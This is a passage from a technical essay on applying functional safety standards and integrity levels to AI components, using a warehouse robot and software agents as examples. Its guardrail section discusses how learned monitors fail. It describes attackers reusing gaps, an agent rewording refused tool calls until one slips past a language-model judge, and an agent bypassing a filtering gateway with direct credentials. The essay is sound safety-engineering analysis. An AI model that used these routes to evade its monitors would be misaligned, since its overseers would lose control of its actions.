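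The third condition seems very hard to meet for a neural network. Brazendale (1995) warned that even conventional computer-based systems have failure modes that are complex, very numerous and not always predictable. The robot's builders can avoid much of the difficulty by looking only at what the AI component can do to the wheels. It can command too much speed, steer the wrong way, omit a stop or send a command late. The builders can assume that each of these failures will happen at the worst moment, whatever its cause inside the network. They must then make sure the layer covers all of them. A layer that checks only forward speed would not prevent a turn that swings a loaded shelf into somebody.

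A software agent is harder to treat this way. If it can run any command on a server, the range of its dangerous outputs has no obvious limit, and its builders may have to restrict its tools before they can meet the third condition.

### What the clause demands of the robot's layer

The fourth condition causes the most trouble. If the layer runs on the planner's computer and detects people with the planner's lidar, it is not separate from the control system, so the builders have two options.

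They can separate the layer by giving it its own scanner, logic and path to the brakes. The layer then becomes a safety-related system and must meet the whole SIL 2 requirement, a PFH below 10⁻⁶, without any contribution from the control system. It therefore also has to catch nearly every dangerous command. Even if its hardware never failed, it could miss no more than one in 100,000.

Otherwise they must designate the entire control system as safety-related and develop all of it, including the AI component, to SIL 2. The dangerous command rate would have to fall from 0.1 to below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a more than 100,000-fold reduction. EEMUA's *Safety-Related Control System* applies that term to any system that actively controls equipment and could enter an unsafe state if it departs from its design intent. The robot's controller fits this description.

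Wilson and Black suggest that designating the control system as safety-related may be the better choice when it causes most of the demands, or when improving it costs less than building a protection system to a higher safety integrity level. The robot meets the first condition, because almost every demand on its layer comes from the AI component. But engineers added the layer because they could not verify that component, so improving the component is unlikely to be cheaper.

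According to BSI, IEC 61508 does not cover a single electronic system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1. A layer that only stops a light toy robot from bumping into furniture might qualify for this exemption, but the warehouse robot's layer does not.

### How much credit the process industry allows

IEC 61511 is more permissive, because it lets designers claim some credit for a protection inside the ordinary control system. Kenexis illustrates this with a fired heater, in which a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A separate safety system can shut off the fuel, but restarting the heater takes a long time. Many operators therefore delay that shutdown and program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first, which protects the tubes while somebody restores the flow.

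The plant is safer for having this function, so operators want credit for it. Clause 9.3.2 limits the credit to a risk reduction factor of 10, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that anyone who claims more must design and manage the control system according to the standard. For a control system that does not conform, the standard also limits the number of layers that designers can claim in one accident sequence:

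| What starts the sequence | Control-system layers allowed | Greatest total risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of the control system | 1 | 10 |
| Something else | 2 | 100 |

In the heater example, if a broken pump starts the sequence, the operator can claim both the minimum-flame function and an alarm that warns staff when the tubes are too hot. If a failed flow controller starts it, the operator can claim only one of them. Marszal adds that this probably can't be the minimum-flame function, because that function uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

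These limits are current, since the set of standards that IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 edition of the first part with its 2017 amendment. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) also gives 100 as the total for two layers, and attributes the limit to the control system's designers not having followed IEC 61511.

Fault tree analysis supports the limit of two. Marszal reports that two control-system layers can reach a combined factor of 100 if they share only the central processor, but that three cannot reach 1,000. For example, if the shared processor fails on one demand in 500 and each layer otherwise fails on one in 10, two layers fail together with a probability of about 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012, a factor of 83. Three fail together with a probability of about 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003, a factor of 333 instead of 1,000. Adding layers could never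 raise the factor above 500, because a processor failure would disable them all.

A standby backup controller does not solve this problem. It takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main controller, so the main controller stays in control after an undetected fault. The two controllers also share parts, such as the firmware that runs the diagnostics. For these reasons, IEC 61511 does not count such a backup as independent.

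To claim even a factor of 10, the operator must document the function, test it regularly, control changes to it and protect it from tampering. A newer American standard, ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, extends this kind of management to credited functions outside the formal safety system. Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* reports that many companies had not previously managed those functions this way.

IEC 61511 does not apply to warehouse robots, but its limits give a sense of scale. If the layer stayed inside the robot's control system, the AI component would be both part of that system and the source of the demand. The builders could claim only one layer, which would reduce dangerous commands from one in 10 hours to one in 100 hours. That is still 10,000 times the tolerable rate. If the layer used the same lidar as the planner, they could probably claim nothing, for the same reason as with the heater's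 flow sensor. An older table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) is stricter, allowing credit for the control system only if it is not associated with the event that started the sequence.

### Monitors on the same computer and on a separate one

The software part of IEC 61508 does not require a separate computer at every safety integrity level. One of its software architecture techniques is the diverse monitor, a program written to a different specification from the main program's. The monitor only has to keep the main program's actions safe and does not check whether they are correct. The 2010 edition grades two versions of the technique as follows.

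| Where the monitor runs | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same computer, with independence between the two programs | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | No recommendation |
| On a separate computer | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

At SIL 2, the robot's level, the standard recommends both versions equally. It prefers the separate computer only at SIL 4. The table helps developers choose techniques for software they are already developing as safety-related, which is a different matter from the one in clause 7.5.2.4. It therefore does not support putting the layer beside the planner, though it may seem to. Adding a diverse monitor to SIL 2 software makes that software more robust, but both programs still have to meet SIL 2, so the table does not justify leaving the monitored program without a level.

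### Interference in cars and external controls in medical devices

In the car industry, the corresponding test is freedom from interference, which ISO 26262 defines as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure spreads from one element to another, as when a planner writes to the wrong part of memory and corrupts the monitor's speed limit. Developers who cannot show freedom from interference between elements that share a computer must develop all of those elements to the highest ASIL among them. A learned planner without an ASIL that shares a processor with an ASIL D brake monitor would therefore have to be developed to ASIL D.

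ASIL decomposition requires independence, which is a stronger property than freedom from interference. If a processor overheats and stops both the planner and the monitor, neither program has interfered with the other, but one cause has disabled both. Showing freedom from interference allows developers to keep the monitor at a higher integrity level than the planner, but it does not show that the monitor will be working when the planner fails.

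Medical-device makers follow a rule that depends even more clearly on where the protection is. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has three safety classes:

- Class A, if a software failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk
- Class B, if it can lead to an unacceptable risk of non-serious injury
- Class C, if it can lead to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury

To choose the class, manufacturers assume the software will fail, and then consider only protections outside that software system. For example, the program in an infusion pump might calculate the dose and also check that the result is below a maximum. The check does not lower the program's class, because the manufacturer has assumed that the whole program fails. A separate circuit that physically limits the flow can lower it. The 2006 edition recognised only hardware protections for this purpose. Since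 the 2015 amendment, manufacturers can also count other external measures, including an independent software system.

Under this rule, manufacturers do not have to argue about how often software fails, which is an advantage for a learned component. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on where the manufacturer draws the boundary of the software system. Moving the dose check into a separately named program on the same processor would change the diagram but do little to change the risk, so the manufacturer must also show that the two programs are actually separate.

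### Diagnostics and safety functions

Some layers are diagnostics rather than control features or separate safety systems. Diagnostics look for faults in the equipment that carries out a safety function. If the robot's layer has two scanner channels and stops the robot when they disagree, the comparison is a diagnostic. Braking because a person is within the stopping distance is a safety function. The two are easy to confuse because both stop the robot.

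A diagnostic gets no separate credit because the safety function's PFH already includes its benefit. Suppose the layer's hardware fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, and diagnostics detect 90% of those failures in time to stop the robot. The undetected failures then occur at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. An analyst who also treated the diagnostics as a separate protection with a factor of 10 would count them twice, arriving at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and wrongly claiming SIL 3.

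The same figures show why developers normally have to build the diagnostic to the safety function's level. If a programming error disables the diagnostic, the function's PFH goes back to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. ISO 26262 makes an exception for mechanisms that only reveal hidden faults in another safety mechanism. For an ASIL D requirement, developers may build such a mechanism to ASIL B, because two things have to go wrong before anyone is hurt.

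A diagnostic also has to be fast enough. For a single-channel function in high-demand mode, IEC 61508 allows credit for diagnostics only if they either detect the fault and bring the equipment to a safe state before the hazardous event can happen, or run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. With one demand every 10 hours, the robot's diagnostics would have to run at least every six minutes to meet the second condition. A fault would then stay hidden for three minutes on average, so a dangerous command would rarely arrive during that time.

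The distinction matters most when a neural network performs part of a safety function. Suppose the layer uses a network to detect people, and a smaller program checks whether the network's outputs are plausible. That program is a diagnostic inside the detection function. The network and the program must meet a single SIL together, so the developers cannot assign SIL 2 to the program and no SIL to the network.

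### When partitioning on one processor is enough

The obvious objection to this view is that a second scanner, a second computer and separate wiring make every robot heavier and more expensive, and add parts that can fail. Operating systems can already keep programs apart on one processor, a technique called partitioning. Aircraft makers routinely use it to run software of different safety levels on the same computer.

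IEC 61508 accepts this in principle. If one computer runs both safety and non-safety software, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures of the non-safety software cannot harm the safety functions. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has an annex on techniques for preventing such harm, which covers spatial independence, temporal independence and the supporting software. Another volume of the draft, which IEC also circulated in 2025, adds definitions of levels of independence and diagnostic functions. Both volumes may still change before publication.

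Spatial independence means the AI component cannot alter the layer's data or program. Memory protection in the processor can enforce this for ordinary programs. But a neural network often runs on a graphics processor that writes to memory directly, so the developers must show that the protection covers those writes too.

Temporal independence means that the AI component cannot make the layer run late. In the earlier example, the monitor applied the brakes 1.3 m from a person, and the robot stopped with 10 cm to spare. If a burst of heavy computation in the neural network makes the monitor miss that check, the robot is 1.1 m away at the next one. It needs 1.2 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.6 m/s. The collision happens even though every program produced the correct result, because one result came a tenth of a second late. The developers therefore need a limit on how long the layer's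 check can take in the worst case, including delays when the network and the monitor compete for memory, and a scheduler that always reserves that much time for the check.

The developers must also show that commands cannot reach the wheels without passing through the layer. If the planner can send a message directly to the motor controller, it can bypass the layer, however well protected the layer is. The equivalent mistake for an agent's tool calls is to set up a gateway to filter them but leave the agent with a password that lets it call the tools directly.

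All these arguments depend on the operating system that keeps the partitions apart. If a fault in the operating system can defeat the protection, it must meet the same SIL as the layer, even though it performs no safety function. This requirement can cancel much of the saving, because a general-purpose operating system is far larger than the layer. Developers often choose a small operating system designed for safety work instead.

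Partitioning also does not protect against a failure of the processor itself. If the processor freezes just after a command to drive, the planner and the layer both stop working and the robot keeps moving. A common remedy is a watchdog, a timer on a separate circuit that cuts drive power unless the layer resets it at regular intervals. At SIL 2, this small piece of hardware is a reasonable alternative to a second computer. The builders still have to deal with the shared lidar, because partitioning separates only the programs.

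## The view that a learned safety function needs its own integrity level

A third group of engineers holds that any component that performs a safety function needs an integrity level, whether it was programmed or trained. Separating the layer from the planner is not enough if the layer relies on a neural network to find people, because that network can miss a worker kneeling beside a shelf even if it has its own scanner and processor.

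This matters most when the enforcement layer is learned. An anomaly detector, for example, learns what normal sensor data look like and stops the robot when the data look unfamiliar. For software agents, developers often use a second language model as a judge to allow or block each proposed tool call. Neither layer follows a rule short enough for an engineer to verify.

### The controller as a black box

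Braband and Schäbe, two specialists in safety assessment, make the basic argument in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Hazard analysts ask what harm a controller's wrong outputs could cause and what else might prevent it. They treat the controller as a black box, so their answers don't depend on whether it contains relays, a program or a neural network. An AI system that performs a safety function therefore gets a SIL by the same method as any other system. Only the rules for checking whether it achieves that SIL may differ.

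Braband and Schäbe expect self-driving systems to need a SIL, as well as nursing robots that give medicine or carry patients. Whether face recognition needs one depends on what its result activates. They think an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. That seems generous, because an override only helps if the person notices the error in time.

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid assessing an AI system in depth. Either its errors have no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. Such a conventional system is an enforcement layer, so they agree with the view that the layer is the safety system, provided the layer is simple. A language-model judge is not simple, so developers who use one to avoid assessing the agent have to assess the judge instead.

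### A share of the failure budget for the model

Braband and Schäbe argue that even careful development cannot make a learned model's faults negligible, because machine learning is a form of statistical fitting, which always leaves some errors. They propose giving the model part of the failure probability the SIL allows.

Their worked example sorts objects into two groups using a single number, and it can be adapted to the robot. Suppose the detector turns each scene into a score, which is low when a person is in the path and high when the path is clear. The robot stops if the score is at or below a threshold z. If the scores for scenes with a person follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of missing a person is

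α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Of the PFD of 0.1 at the SIL 1 limit, Braband and Schäbe allow 0.05 for hardware failures and 0.05 for the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's share as follows:

α + 2γ = 0.05, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The developers have to estimate m and σ from a sample, and they calculate a limit for each. The chance that the true value is worse than the limit is γ for each estimate, so γ is counted twice.

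If the developers knew m and σ exactly, they could set the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. With estimates from 100 scenes, they have to assume the unfavourable end of each confidence interval, which moves the threshold to about 2.6 measured standard deviations. The robot then stops more often when nobody is there.

The same split at the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 requires a threshold only about 4.1 standard deviations from the mean, if m and σ are known. This result depends on the scores still following a normal distribution that far out, where a sample of 100 scenes will almost certainly contain no data. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known.

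They also count the model's errors as random failures, which is slightly misleading. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so its misses are systematic failures. The miss fraction depends on both the network and the scenes that occur in the warehouse. It can change if the operator moves the robot to a building with poorer lighting, even if the software stays the same.

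### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), published that January as technical report TR 5469, sets out a scheme for deciding how to treat AI in safety-related systems. The scheme combines a usage level, which describes how the AI can affect the safety function, with a technology class, which describes how far developers can meet existing safety standards. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has the same text.

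| Usage level | Where developers use the AI | Can it lead to automated decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | Yes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Only while developing the safety-related system | Yes, in the function they develop with it |
| B2 | Only while developing the safety-related system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Not a criterion |
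| D | Outside the safety function and isolated, so that it has no effect on it | Not a criterion |

In class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, no suitable methods are known. A single AI component can contain elements of more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is class II or III.

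Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements suited to its usage level, except at level D. For class III, the committee knew of no adequate requirements at levels A1 to C when it published the report. Level D is open to all three classes because isolation protects the safety function at that level. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning during operation.

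Two researchers at a German institute for occupational safety criticised a draft of the scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the usage levels ignore how much risk the whole system poses. They also pointed out that the classes depend on compliance with standards rather than on features of the technology, even though the report was written because AI lacked standards.

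The objection about risk is easier to answer, because the SIL already covers risk. A toy robot and a warehouse robot may both have a level A1 detector, but the hazard analysis will give them different targets. The objection about the classes is more serious. Two assessors can disagree about whether a network is class II or class III, and the definitions won't resolve this, because they depend on whether the available methods are good enough.

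### Placing the planner, the monitor and the judge

TR 5469 includes a worked example very close to the robot's layer, a neural network that helps a warehouse vehicle decide when to stop. The committee rated it A1 and class II. The other placements below are based on the report's definitions, and the classes in particular are a matter of judgement.

| Component | Role | Usage level | Likely class |
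|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's planner, with a separate enforcement layer | Causes demands on the layer | C | II or III |
| Robot's planner, in a control system designated as safety-related | Takes part in the safety function | A1 | II or III |
| Network that detects people for the layer | Determines when the robot stops | A1 | II |
| Anomaly detector added to a stop function that already meets SIL 2 | Provides extra protection | C | II |
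| Language-model judge with risk reduction credit | Decides which tool calls go through | A1 | III |
| Language-model judge without credit | Provides extra protection | C | III |

The planner is at level C, so its developers would have to meet some requirements, though not those of a SIL 2 function. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the robot's planner causes a demand every ten hours. The developers could argue for level D if they ran the planner in a sandbox, but a sandbox doesn't stop it from sending dangerous commands to the layer.

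The language-model judge is probably class III because nobody can fully specify which tool calls are harmful. For example, deleting a thousand files may be what the user asked for or a disaster, depending on a conversation from the day before. A judge with a narrower task, such as checking outgoing messages for customers' card numbers, might qualify as class II. If an outside supplier hosts the judge, the supplier may replace the model while the safety argument still describes the old one.

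A judge at level C can still prevent a great deal of harm, but its developers can't rely on it when showing that the remaining risk is tolerable.

### How a learned stop function reaches class II

In the warehouse example, cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software builds a three-dimensional model from these estimates and stops the motor if anything is too close. The example assumes that the software for navigation and tasks is isolated from the safety functions. Only the network and its distance estimates need new methods, because existing standards cover the rest.

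The developers consider three stages: acquiring data, training the network and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose the properties that matter, such as robustness when the warehouse differs from the training images. They then choose methods for achieving each property and criteria for accepting the result. To make the network verifiable, for instance, they define a correct output for each input and measure errors in single pixels, whole images, sequences and the complete data set. They also decide in advance how much testing will be enough.

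The training and test data have to match the hazard analysis. If the analysts have identified a kneeling worker as a hazardous situation, the developers must check that the data include kneeling workers and cover reasonable variations, such as a worker half hidden by a box. The data need enough varied examples of each situation, and the network's results must stay stable under small changes in the image.

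All this is sensible, but the example contains no acceptance thresholds or test results. The committee rated the network class II because it could identify suitable methods, not because a network had passed the tests. With that rating, developers can argue for SIL 2, but they still have to produce the evidence.

### The standards now in preparation

TR 5469 is guidance, but ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI as a development tool. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. According to the project record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed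 on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is still some way from publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. IEC circulated the draft of part 1 for a vote that closed in May 2025. Under that draft, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to class III software, but it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs such software. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 processor for a language-model judge, even though that rating would be no evidence about the judge's decisions.

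The drafts are not yet consistent. IEC's draft of part 3, which covers software, lists classes I, II and III together in its scope without mentioning any additional condition for class II. The committee will presumably correct this before the third edition appears, probably in 2027. Until then, developers have to use the 2010 edition.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers in December 2024. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors and insufficient performance in AI elements, and supplements ISO 26262 without replacing its ASILs. Work on it continues, and ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a February proposal for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

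The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) introduces learning assurance, in which developers justify the data, the training process and the trained model's performance. This is meant to supply the evidence that reviews of ordinary source code cannot. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

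### Whether the technique tables fit learned software

A common objection to giving a learned function a SIL is that developers cannot meaningfully meet the existing software requirements. The tables of techniques for each SIL in IEC 61508 are intended for software that people design and program.

For example, the tables include test coverage of every branch in a program, because an untested branch may contain a fault. Neural networks typically have no branching statements, so a few images could exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about which people the network will miss. Rules about programming languages apply to the libraries that run the network but hardly to its weights. Traceability is difficult too. Developers are supposed to trace each safety requirement to the software that implements it, but they can't tell from a requirement to detect every pedestrian whether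 they have considered people in wheelchairs.

A table in the 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself during operation. Braband and Schäbe argue that these entries don't rule out a trained function that is part of the normal design, because they concern AI that reacts to faults in a control system and so makes the system unpredictable. According to TR 5469, both entries are under review.

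An annex of TR 5469 goes through the tables one technique at a time. Many of the techniques also work for AI, including fault tree analysis, black-box testing and version control. Others need a substitute. For example, a limit on the number of lines in a module could become a limit on the number of network parameters. For detecting people, existing sensor standards already require a certain number of measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance, regardless of the software used.

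That last reply is convincing for the robot, because testers can place a target of known size at a known distance and check whether the layer detects it. It is less convincing for a language-model judge, since nobody has a standard harmful tool call to test it with.

Under IEC's draft of part 1, developers may claim to have achieved the target once they meet all the requirements, which rest on practical experience and judgement. Industry has decades of that experience with conventional software but very little with trained models. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. Developers of learned functions therefore have to rely more on measured performance.

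### How many tests a level requires

Suppose a layer fails on a fraction p of demands. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, the developers need enough tests to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Level to be shown | PFD must be below | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
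| SIL 1 | 0.1 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |

If hardware failures use up half of the permitted PFD, as in Braband and Schäbe's example, the number of tests doubles to 6,000. A company with a test track can still manage that many, so the statistics do not prevent a learned layer from earning an integrity level in low-demand mode.

Making the tests independent and representative is harder. Three thousand video frames of one person walking past a robot amount to little more than one test. The tests also have to reflect the mix of situations in which the layer must act, and developers often know little about that mix before the robot is in service.

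TR 5469 suggests including more of the rare but serious situations in the tests than would occur naturally. This is good practice, but the test failure rate then no longer estimates the failure rate on real demands. Suppose kneeling workers make up 1% of real demands but half of the tests, and the network misses 4% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would fail about 2% of the tests but only about 0.14% of real demands. The lower figure is correct only if kneeling workers do make up 1% of real demands.

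A layer also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true PFD is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p tests without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A test plan can allow one failure, but showing a PFD below 0.01 then takes about 470 tests instead of 300.

Whenever developers change the model, they have to start counting its test results from zero again. If they add images of kneeling workers and retrain the network, it may get worse at detecting people who are standing. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, so testing only the corrected case is not enough. The developers can replay old recordings with little effort, but if they used those recordings to choose the new model, the test is biased in its favor.

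Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. Suppose a test is designed to have only a 5% chance of accepting a layer whose PFD is exactly at the limit. If a team tests five versions of such a layer and releases the first one that passes, the chance that at least one will pass is 23%.

The warehouse robot needs far more testing than the table suggests because its layer works in high-demand mode. Showing that the layer stays within its limit of one missed demand in 100,000 takes about 300,000 demands without a miss, even if the hardware never fails. At the planner's demand rate, one robot would take 342 years to accumulate that many, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four months. The fleet would need another form of protection during those months because nobody would yet know whether the layer met its limit.

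Braband and Schäbe reach a similar conclusion about relying on past operation. For SIL 4, they require 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure. (They print 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, but the 3/p rule gives 3 × 10⁵.) They conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself, and suggest that designers of critical systems use only simpler types of model so that this analysis remains possible.

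Developers can reduce the burden by staging demands or simulating them. A simulator can produce 300,000 dangerous commands quickly, but it has to reproduce whatever makes the real network fail, such as glare from a wet floor. TR 5469 therefore calls for developers to validate the simulator against physical tests.

### Measured guardrails and their error rates

Researchers have measured several learned layers for language models, usually called guardrails. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) presents one for agents that use websites. This guardrail extracts rules from written policies and links them to the actions they govern. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail retrieves the relevant rules and checks the action against them using tools and program code. The paper also introduces a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of instructions and agent behaviour, covering six web environments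 and seven categories of risk, and uses known attacks to produce the unsafe cases. It reports a rule recall of 90.1%, meaning that the guardrail identified about nine in ten of the rules it should have.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot guardrail that checks the user's inputs and the model's outputs for dangerous information about weapons. Anthropic trained the guardrail's classifiers on data generated by language models that followed a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

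A successor, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, withstood about 198,000 attempts by hired attackers, who found one high-risk vulnerability.

These results show that learned guardrails can stop most attacks of the kinds tested, but they do not by themselves establish an integrity level. If the failure rates were treated as probabilities of failure on demand, ShieldAgent's failure to identify 9.9% of rules would just fall in the SIL 1 band. The first set of classifiers let through about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which would also be SIL 1. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be better than SIL 4 requires.

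None of these conversions is valid, because a PFD is the fraction of demands on which the safety function fails, and the benchmarks measure other things. ShieldAgent could miss one rule and still block the action because of another, or identify the right rule and apply it wrongly. Most of the 198,000 attempts might have failed even without a classifier, in which case they were not demands on it.

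Even if each missed rule corresponded to one missed demand, the ShieldAgent result would not establish SIL 1. With 3,000 independent cases and an observed failure rate of 9.9%, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 10.8%, which is above the SIL 1 limit.

The mix of cases is also a problem, because a benchmark's designers choose how much each case counts, while the PFD depends on how often each situation occurs in service. An office agent that nobody attacks may still place demands on the safety function every day because it misunderstands instructions. A benchmark made up of attacks provides little evidence about how the function handles those demands.

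Attackers also make the mix unstable. An attacker who finds a gap in a guardrail can use it repeatedly and tell others, whereas studying a relay does not make it fail more often. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. Once attackers have found a gap, the share of attacks that succeed depends mainly on how quickly the developers close it.

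Benchmarks also leave out the rest of the safety function. The judge may identify a harmful call correctly but answer after the call has run, or the agent may have a way around the gateway. If the judge's hosting service is down, the result depends on whether the gateway blocks every call or lets them all through. A PFD has to include all of these failures, and also cases where the judge and the agent make the same mistake.

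An agent may also reword a refused call and try again. If the judge misses a harmful call with probability 0.1 and the misses are independent, ten attempts give the agent a 65% chance of getting the call through. Developers can reduce this risk by suspending the agent after the first refusal, or by adding a fixed rule that blocks the most dangerous calls however the agent words them.

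## The view that hazards must be sought in the whole control loop

An integrity level measures how dependably a function meets its specification, whether engineers assign the level to the enforcement layer, the controller or a neural network. A fourth group of engineers worries more about the specification. They argue that many of the worst accidents happen while every part is working as designed, so analysts have to look for hazards in the whole control loop, including the operators, the sensors and the enforcement layer.

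### Accidents without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Pilots slow an aircraft after touchdown partly with thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forward. Reversers are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's control system blocks the command to deploy them until switches detect weight on the wheels. The block is an enforcement layer, although the controller it supervises is a person. The Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, the switches did not register its weight, and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but this pushed the aircraft forward, and it ran into a highway embankment.

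The Mars Polar Lander is a similar case. Its software used sensors on the legs to determine when to shut down the descent engines. False signals were normal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

These were systematic failures, which IEC 61508 already covers, but the usual methods may not have found them. An FMEA of the Tupolev might well have listed a weight switch that fails to register the ground. The analyst would probably have pictured a broken switch and looked up how often switches break, without considering a soft landing in a crosswind. An FMEA also gives the analyst little reason to ask how the pilots would respond, and their response made the aircraft speed up.

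Leveson and Thomas blame the older methods' assumption that analysts can study each component separately and then combine the results. This works if components behave the same way alone as they do together and have no feedback loops between them. A planner and its enforcement layer form a feedback loop, because each time the layer stops the robot, the planner faces a situation that its own commands would not have produced.

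The handbook also reports that whenever researchers compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA-type methods and other techniques, STPA found every cause the others did and many more. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA and wrote that chapter, so the claim needs support from people with less at stake.

### Khlaaf's argument about AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies this criticism to AI. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023 and posted it as a preprint in June 2026.

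Engineers developed FMEA and fault trees for hardware, whose random failures they can list and count. An AI component's failures are systematic and much harder to list. Engineers can work out much of an ordinary program's behaviour from its design, but Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines only how the model learns, not what it learns. She concludes that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems.

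She also objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. One of her examples is a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn, which it can do by cutting in front of a lorry. The car needs a separate safety requirement, such as never crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

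Khlaaf keeps the usual process, in which analysts start from hazards and tolerable risk and give each safety function a target safety integrity level. She considers it necessary to add STPA or a safety case, because complex parts can interact in ways that the other steps miss. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

She sees two difficulties with using this process for AI. Analysts struggle to set a tolerable risk for failures that nobody can quantify, and many of the techniques that justify confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not apply to learned models. Both difficulties are smaller for a conventional enforcement layer than for the component it supervises. Her criticism of FMEA and fault trees also barely applies to the layer's scanner, relays and brakes, which wear out at rates engineers can estimate.

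To make the analysis of an AI system manageable, Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system should work. She argues against trying to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, since nobody certifies vehicles in general. For the warehouse robot, Negri specifies an indoor building with a structured layout, lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux and at most 40 robots in a zone. Analysts can then ask what happens within those limits and what happens outside them, such as when a busy warehouse puts 50 robots in one zone.

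### The four steps of STPA

In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Negri lists three losses for the robot: a worker's injury or death, damage to the warehouse, and interrupted work. His three hazards are that the robot touches or comes very close to a worker, that it moves at speed near people, and that it enters a restricted zone or can't move.

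The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint. A robot that delivers shelves to pickers has to come close to them, so the constraint must be more precise than the hazard. Negri requires the robot to stay farther from any person than its braking distance, which is zero when parked. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name components at this stage. If "lidar failure" is on the list of hazards, people will study the lidar and overlook the other ways a robot can reach a worker.

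In the second step, analysts draw the control loop. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a controller as an algorithm, person or organisation that makes decisions to control something. The controller sends control actions, receives feedback and relies on a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. Negri's original design has a human operator at the top, then a navigation controller containing the perception network, the planner and the motion controller, and the physical robot at the bottom. The drawing already shows two weaknesses. The operator receives only periodic logs, so can't see the perception network getting worse. The local safety logic can choose only between normal operation and an emergency stop.

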